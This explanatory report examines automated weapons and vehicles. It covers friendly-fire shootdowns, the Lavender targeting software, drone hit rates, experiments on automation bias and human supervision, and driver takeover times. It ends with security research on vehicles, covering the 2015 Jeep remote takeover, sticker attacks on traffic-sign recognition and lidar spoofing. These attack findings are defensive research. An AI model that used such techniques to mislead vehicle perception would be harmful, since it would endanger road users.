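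The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word here means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

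US Central Command, which ran the war, put more emphasis on the aircraft's failed IFF. Its investigators concluded that the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself after an officer ordered the launchers made ready. If that is right, nobody specifically approved this mistaken attack, unlike the one on the Tornado.

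The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It also found that Patriots, radar aircraft and ships did not share data well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, it criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the training that taught operators to trust the software. That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

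The board recommended giving operators more control. It still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether its two mistaken shootdowns are divided by engagements or by sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study of how people and the system worked together, puts the rate at 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by US batteries. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Dividing by 41,000 sorties instead gives a rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,500.

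Both figures are correct. The first is the share of launches that were mistakes. The second is only a rough estimate of a pilot's risk on one flight, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a high share of mistaken launches.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous.

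The case is useful because investigators could compare what the crew had believed with recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and helps the crew aim missiles. The table uses the findings of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Descending towards the ship |
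| IFF signal | Only the code of a type that airliners use | Also a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. An operator had to move the IFF receiver's range setting by hand to follow the airliner, and investigators thought he had left it on the airfield.

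The crew had about seven minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. In the last minute, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain relayed the reports to him without checking the display in front of him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the information to that expectation.

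Another explanation, from the Navy historian Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, is that the sensors were right but the way the computer handled track numbers helped cause the error. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to match the one used by another ship, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. This doesn't fully explain why one sailor kept reporting a descent.

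Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unknown aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at his ship and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal".

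The USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, was less well equipped than the *Vincennes*, but Cox writes that its commander correctly concluded from the aircraft's climb and lack of radar emissions that it was an airliner. The commander said nothing because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

Crowe recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

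### Human control in practice

The people who fired on the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong, while the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct sensor data. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented either attack, because people approved both.

Hawley's team traced the Patriot shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the warnings never reached the training courses. Crews practised routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

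The crew's role had also gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it as engineers automated more of it, but the Army didn't adapt its training or procedures. Hawley argues that effective control means soldiers make the final decision themselves instead of uncritically accepting the computer's recommendation. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept such advice even when other information contradicts it, support his concern.

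Larry Lewis of CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, had briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he argues that people should exercise control throughout the targeting process, not only when a weapon fires. The Tornado case fits this argument well, because narrower criteria in the computer or a route that avoided the Patriots might have saved the aircraft, and people could have arranged both without time pressure. A later CNA report (2019) treats friendly fire and civilian casualties as safety problems that need technical and operational expertise, and warns against both trusting AI too much and refusing to use it.

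More human control has a cost, though, because it slows the crew down in a heavy missile attack.

### More recent friendly fire

Aegis was involved in another mistaken shootdown on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* destroyed an F/A-18F from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also narrowly missed a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other causes. Hawley had found similar weaknesses in training 17 years earlier.

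Friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E jets over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, suggesting that the missiles were fired from the ground. According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Wall Street Journal's sources instead said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, but Reuters could not verify this.

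Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that investigators were examining whether the IFF system had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. Valduga (2026) writes in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by late September, public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification.

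If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot who could choose whether to fire made the mistake, so the case is evidence more about people than about automatic weapons. It is still relevant because a fair assessment of automatic weapons compares them with humans, who also make mistakes.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use large numbers of small attack drones. A pilot usually steers the drone through a video link, which often fails near the target because of jamming or because the drone flies too low for a good signal. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and software tracks it in the video and steers the drone into it. A person still chooses the target, so such a drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile more than an autonomous weapon.

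Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted that drones guided by AI would hit theirs around 80% of the time.

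The two accounts give similar rates with guidance but different rates without it. One reports a rise from 15% to 75%, a fivefold improvement, and the other a rise from 40% to 80%, a doubling. The 80% was a forecast, and the figures come from people close to the drone programme, with no published list of launches that outsiders could check.

A reported hit rate could depend as much on how it is calculated as on the drone's software. If 60% of launched drones get close enough for the pilot to select a target, and the guidance hits 75% of those targets, the hit rate is 75% per selected target but 45% per launched drone. Neither figure measures mistakes about the target's identity, because hitting a civilian van counts as a hit if the pilot mistook it for a military one.

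In June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten drones operating without human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Nobody has independently confirmed this. A Ukrainian manufacturer said the drones send back no video, which would leave even their users with little evidence of whom they had killed.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

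The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted down people.

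The panel, which was monitoring the arms embargo, established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya. It did not document a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or identify anyone killed in one. The passage about retreating fighters also covers remotely piloted drones, so it doesn't show which weapon hit whom. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone can't attack without an operator's command. STM has an interest in saying this, but the panel's report doesn't contain the evidence needed to refute it.

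### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that, according to press reports, rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Officers then decided whether to attack the people it marked, which makes it decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. This distinction matters less if the officers hardly check its output.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved it for wide use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

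The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must verify each target independently.

If the reported 10% error rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. Also, no one outside the army checked the sample, and intelligence files may be wrong about who belongs to Hamas.

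### The base-rate problem

Suppose a system for recognising combatants correctly classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians, and an army uses it in a town of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are combatants. It flags 475 of the combatants. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 civilians, which is another 475 people, so half the people it flags are civilians.

In general,

share of flagged people who are combatants = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

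where b is the share of combatants in the population (the base rate), s is the share of combatants the recogniser flags, and f is the share of civilians it flags by mistake. With s at 95% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on where the army uses the recogniser:

| Combatants in the population | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% |

The same software might therefore perform acceptably over a trench line and badly in a city. For civilians to make up only 5% of those flagged in the town, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 380, instead of one in 20. Repeated checks make this harder. At the one-in-20 rate, a drone that examined each civilian ten times would flag about 40% of them at least once if its errors were independent. The actual figure would probably be lower, because errors would tend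 to recur with the same people.

Lavender's reported 90% figure describes people the software had marked, so it already reflects the base rate, and applying the formula to it would count that rate twice. The figure could change if the army used the software on a different population or lowered the score needed to mark someone.

Even the share of civilians among flagged people does not measure the rate of civilian harm, because an army may reject some of the recommendations and its attacks may kill bystanders whom the software never assessed. Suppose an army kills 100 flagged people in separate attacks, 10 of them civilians, and each attack also kills two civilian bystanders. The attacks then kill 210 civilians. If the software identified militants perfectly and the army still made 100 attacks, they would kill 200. Abraham's sources said that the army at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths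 for one junior militant. The army said it judged the expected harm of each attack individually and did not attack when that harm would be excessive.

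## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The usual remedy for a machine that sometimes picks the wrong target is to have a person check its decisions. This assumes that the person will notice an error, know better than the machine and have time to act. Supervision can fail in four main ways:

- the supervisor's attention lapses because the machine hardly ever needs help
- automation bias leads the supervisor to accept a wrong decision
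- the supervisor has too little time to step in
- the supervisor has lost the skill to do the job, as happened with Patriot crews

People can also err in the opposite direction and reject a machine's advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

### What a supervisor adds

The benefit of a supervisor depends on the share of the machine's errors that he or she catches:

errors left = machine's error rate × (1 − share of its errors caught)

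If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a supervisor catches 90% of its errors, one error in 10,000 cases remains. But the 90% has to be the supervisor's success rate on cases that the machine gets wrong, and many of those are hard for people too, for example because an image is blurred or an object is unfamiliar.

Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases, and 80% of those errors fall in hard cases. If the supervisor catches 90% of errors in easy cases and 15% in hard ones, the supervisor catches only 30% overall (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%), and 7 errors remain. An engineer who had tested the supervisor on easy cases and multiplied the machine's error rate by the supervisor's 10% miss rate would have expected 1 error to remain.

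Supervisors also add errors of their own. A supervisor who wrongly overrules the machine in 1% of the 9,990 cases it gets right adds about 100 errors, ten times as many as the machine made alone. These errors vary in severity, because wrongly calling off an attack wastes an opportunity, while wrongly ordering one may kill a civilian.

### Volunteers and cadets with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.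 The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a change for participants with the least background in AI, those at the peak of the curve, and those with the most background.

| Measure of AI background | Least | Peak | Most |
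|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with no background in AI distrust it, those with some rely on it most, and those with a lot are more selective. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

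The pattern is plausible, but the estimates for the most knowledgeable people are based on few participants. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Background was also a weak predictor of whether a particular person would change an answer.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore a better measure of willingness to rely on AI than of how many errors a competent supervisor would catch.

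*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents.

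Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, gives estimates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment should account for some of that advantage, but the groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but acknowledge they can't prove it.

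They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, almost as many as the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice they should have had (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions). Random advice on a question with two possible answers would contradict the cadet only half the time, so the 516 trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

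### Decisions to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real Israeli targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target.

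This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence about how many errors they would catch, because the study compares approval rates, and a person who approves fewer of the AI's strikes across the board rejects good recommendations along with bad ones. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. The cadets watched 20-second clips of a person approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those AI software puts on objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets who saw clear footage, so the team blurred the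 footage and tested 27 more, and again found no significant effect.

The second group was too small for the null result to be strong evidence. In one blurred scenario, the researchers estimated the chance of a correct decision at 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. The direction of this gap was unexpected, and even a gap this large was not statistically significant.

When the footage was clear but the labels were wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets decided correctly 94% of the time if a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person carried an oddly shaped camera. In the other 68% of camera cases, they shot the person. The researchers chose the camera because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. A supervisor would catch far fewer errors in such cases. Cadets also remained confident in their decisions when they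 were wrong.

Other experiments have found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in images that left them uncertain. In both experiments, participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, by contrast, people who received a robot's advice on military ethical dilemmas often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. But people's accounts of how much they rely on a machine may be poor evidence. Many of the Australian cadets said the labels had influenced them, yet the team could not detect an effect on their decisions.

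People's confidence in their own judgement may explain part of the disagreement. The Australians mostly had a good view and trusted what they saw, whereas Holbrook and colleagues made the images ambiguous. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this explanation. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. If people rely on a machine most when they are unsure, they will catch the fewest errors in hard cases, and the 30% in the example is more realistic than the 90%.

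High stakes seem to have the opposite effect, at least among the Israelis. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of when people delegate questions to a computer, also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance.

### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer would soon have learned to be wary, and even those who didn't had no long run of good advice to make them complacent. A supervisor who checks 100 decisions a day by a machine that errs once in 1,000 would encounter an error every ten working days on average.

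That kind of reliability can make people worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Some Australian cadets, by contrast, stopped trusting the labels after they saw the first mistake. Trust built over thousands of correct decisions may be harder to lose, but the experiments were too short to test this.

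Testing directly how well people catch a machine's rare errors would be expensive. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, researchers would have to show people about 100,000 cases to observe 100 errors. They could make errors more frequent, as engineers do with crashes in a simulator when they use importance sampling. But that method assumes that the simulated car reacts to a danger in the same way however often it occurs. Human supervisors pay more attention when they see many errors, so making errors more frequent would change the behavior that researchers want to measure.

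The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants could not change their answers in rounds without advice. A supervisor on the loop often has to notice that something is wrong without being asked, which requires sustained attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s with a task modelled on wartime radar watches and found that people missed more signals after about half an hour.

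Evidence on lost skill is thinner. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers removed the AI. The errors also spread to ambiguous cases. A supervisor who learned the job from a machine may therefore fail to correct it. But learning a wrong rule in a short session is different from an experienced pilot or gunner slowly getting out of practice.

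### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control after a car alerts them. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes a pooled analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably testers who expected to take over, so ordinary owners are likely to be slower.

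Much of the variation in how long drivers need to take control comes from what they are doing when the request arrives. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* finds that non-driving activities, such as using a phone, generally lengthen take-over time.

A driver who has touched the controls may not yet have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an experiment with 540 takeovers in which drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 195 metres in those seven seconds. The slowest driver took more than 21 seconds to regain control after reacting.

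Researchers disagree about how much warning drivers need before taking over. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* gave drivers 7 seconds and reports that past studies gave between 5 and 8. But in tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that when the steering system reached its limits, the takeover warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

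Small differences in warning time can determine whether supervision works. The reaction times in the 540-takeover experiment had a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If they follow a bell curve, about 92% of drivers would start to react within 4 seconds, but only about 16% within 2.5 seconds. If a car errs once in 1,000 cases, at least 8 errors in 10,000 cases would remain uncorrected with the shorter warning, even if every driver who reacted in time avoided the crash.

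All these times start with a request from the car. Driver assistance poses a harder problem when the software does not detect an error, because the driver then has to notice it unprompted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month, ten of them in Volvos that could both steer and control their speed. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are a small sample, but they drove their usual routes, and laboratory research on attention predicts a change in the same direction.

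### Why robotaxi companies removed the driver

In the early 2010s Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, let employees use a driver-assistance system that drove on freeways while they were supposed to watch the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded employees using phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. The company dropped the system and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

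The reasoning for removing the driver was that people supervise a system less attentively as it improves. A driver whose car needs help every few minutes stays alert but gains little from the automation. If the car needs help only once a month, the driver stops watching, and in traffic the car often can't give several seconds of warning. Without a driver to fall back on, engineers have to make the car reach a safe stop by itself. Companies also had a commercial motive, because a robotaxi with a paid driver saves nothing on wages.

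Companies that build driverless cars still use safety drivers during development, and the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car showed that this arrangement can fail. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence that a car can be safe without anyone ready to take the wheel. It doesn't prove that removing the driver made the car safer, since nobody has run the same software over the same roads with an ordinary owner supervising it.

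The remote staff who help these cars have more time to respond than a driver in an emergency, because the car waits for their answer. They can still be wrong. One agent's wrong answer led a Waymo to drive past a stopped school bus.

### Attempts to make supervisors better

Training is the most popular remedy. The West Point results are encouraging, but the two groups compared differed in many ways before either saw an AI's advice. A proper test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias and measure whether they then caught more errors. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, which suggests that very short courses might increase reliance on AI.

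Another approach is to tell supervisors how far to trust the system. In both aircraft experiments, some participants read that their adviser had been extensively tested and others that testing was still under way. Among the 9,000 adults, the description of extensive testing raised the rate at which people switched answers after AI advice by less than two percentage points. Those with little trust in AI largely ignored it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young members of the public in the same comparison changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7% against 11.4%).

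Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust. But the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the reassuring description led cadets to make more errors as well as more corrections. A display that shows the machine's confidence in each decision might work better, provided that confidence is lower when the decision is wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend testing such displays.

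Explanations of an AI's output have mixed effects. They made Israeli personnel as willing to act on intelligence from an AI as on intelligence from humans, which helps if the AI is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work in which explanations led teams to defer blindly to the machine. According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people check the output independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

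A forced delay before supervisors can approve a decision would give them time for such a check, though they may spend it just waiting for the button to become active. None of these experiments compared decisions with and without a delay, but the Australian researchers suspect that their cadets relied less on the labels because they had plenty of time to look at the scene. A delay could work for a list of targets that an army will attack tomorrow, but not for an incoming missile or a car drifting out of its lane.

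The main argument for giving each supervisor fewer machines is that two are less likely to need help at once. Suppose each of ten drones needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too (1 − 0.95⁹). With three drones, the chance falls to about 10%. Both figures are too low if one event can affect several machines at once, as when the San Francisco blackout stalled dozens of Waymos. Fewer machines also mean longer quiet periods, during which the supervisor may become bored.

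### How well volunteers represent soldiers and drivers

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that members of the public could stand in for military personnel, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ at identifying aircraft. The cadets' results weaken that argument. The cadets were better at the task than the public and less easily misled, so surveys of the public probably overestimate how often trained soldiers would follow bad advice.

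Cadets are an imperfect substitute too. Only 4 of the 81 Australians had combat experience. Nobody in these experiments was tired after a night on watch, under fire, or responsible for a real death. Participants also know that researchers are observing them, and drivers in a takeover study expect the car to hand over control before the session ends. These conditions probably make people more attentive than they would be outside a study, so the results probably overstate how well people supervise automated systems.

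The Israeli experiment came closest to real targeting because it used military participants and a copy of a working system. Its participants were reluctant to rely on AI, but press accounts of Lavender describe officers who approved its selections in about 20 seconds. Wartime pressure to attack many targets quickly could explain the difference. Another possibility, according to Kahn and colleagues, is that the early accounts were probably wrong and the army's approvals reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better-trained supervisors would have changed little, because the commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

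## Security tests of vehicles and the rules on foreign-made ones

A crash rate measures accidental failures, averaged over the conditions cars happen to meet, so a dangerous condition that almost never arises hardly affects it. An attacker can create that condition on purpose. Suppose a certain road marking makes a car swerve, and a car meets one by chance once in a billion miles. Waymo's cars would have about a three in four chance of driving their 271 million miles without such a swerve. Someone who knew about the marking could paint it on a busy road and make every passing robotaxi swerve.

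An attacker may also be able to reach many cars at once, because cars in a fleet usually run the same software. Past records are of little use for estimating how likely such an attack is, since that depends on whether somebody wants to carry it out. Researchers therefore test whether particular attacks work, under what conditions and how often.

### The Jeep takeover of 2015

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took partial control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They wanted to show that a stranger could interfere with a car's driving without ever having touched it. Greenberg had agreed to the test but didn't know what they would do. They made the accelerator useless, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, at low speed in a parking lot, they disabled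 the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the mobile network blocked the route the researchers had used. One successful attack was enough to justify the recall because the other vehicles had similar equipment, though it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. The Jeep was an ordinary internet-connected car, not a self-driving one.

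### Misleading signs

Laboratory experiments suggested that self-driving software was easy to fool. In one, a few pieces of tape made a classifier misread a stop sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, and reproduced three published methods of using stickers to hide a sign from software. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers using publicly available programs.

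The researchers ran the tests in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They drove towards altered stop signs and speed limit signs at 5 miles per hour, and counted an attack as a success if the car failed to show the sign on its display. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker three times each. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked.

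The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the methods' inventors tested them on unfamiliar software. The laboratory results also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in every test, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

All the failures behind the 6.7% came from one of the four models, which failed every time against two of the six stop-sign attacks. The other three resisted every attack, so the 6.7% is not the failure rate of each car. An attacker who had run the same tests would choose the vulnerable model and one of those two attacks. Three tries are also so few that, by the failure-free formula, an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing in all of them.

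Wang and colleagues think a memory feature may explain much of the low success rate. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers covered it, and cleared it only when the car passed the spot. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could recognize the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be recognized only once.

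If the camera gets ten independent chances to read a sign, stickers that defeat it 90% of the time would hide the sign completely in only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign would register in 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰) even if it fooled the camera only 10% of the time. When the team recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew exactly how the software worked.

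But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had this feature, and the one model without it resisted all six attacks. The road tests also covered only hidden signs, although the team's analysis implies that fake signs are the easier attack. A fake stop sign could make an automated car brake in moving traffic.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands. All four cars had a human driver who could see the real sign, so the tests don't show how often an altered sign would cause a crash or how a robotaxi would respond.

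### Interference with lidar

An outside laser can add false readings to a vehicle's lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports experiments on whether this interference can make a vehicle misjudge its position. On research vehicles, it caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three popular positioning programs that the researchers tried. The result does not show that a commercial robotaxi would leave its lane.

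Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that earlier lidar attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where many distinct features help a vehicle work out its position. They developed an attack that succeeds more often in these places, and a defence that checks the lidar against motion sensors most autonomous vehicles already carry. They report that the defence detected the attack and reduced the resulting position error. Robotaxis work mainly in cities, and the new attack shows that the protection these surroundings gave against earlier attacks may not last.

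The success rate for fooling a vehicle's sensor overstates the chance of a crash, because a fooled sensor doesn't always cause one. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes the steps between interference and a collision. False readings may hide an obstacle from the lidar, but the car will hit it only if the interference continues at close range, the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors, and the car then plans a bad route. If each of these three steps had an even chance, one successful interference in eight would end in a collision.

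### Tests on military target recognition

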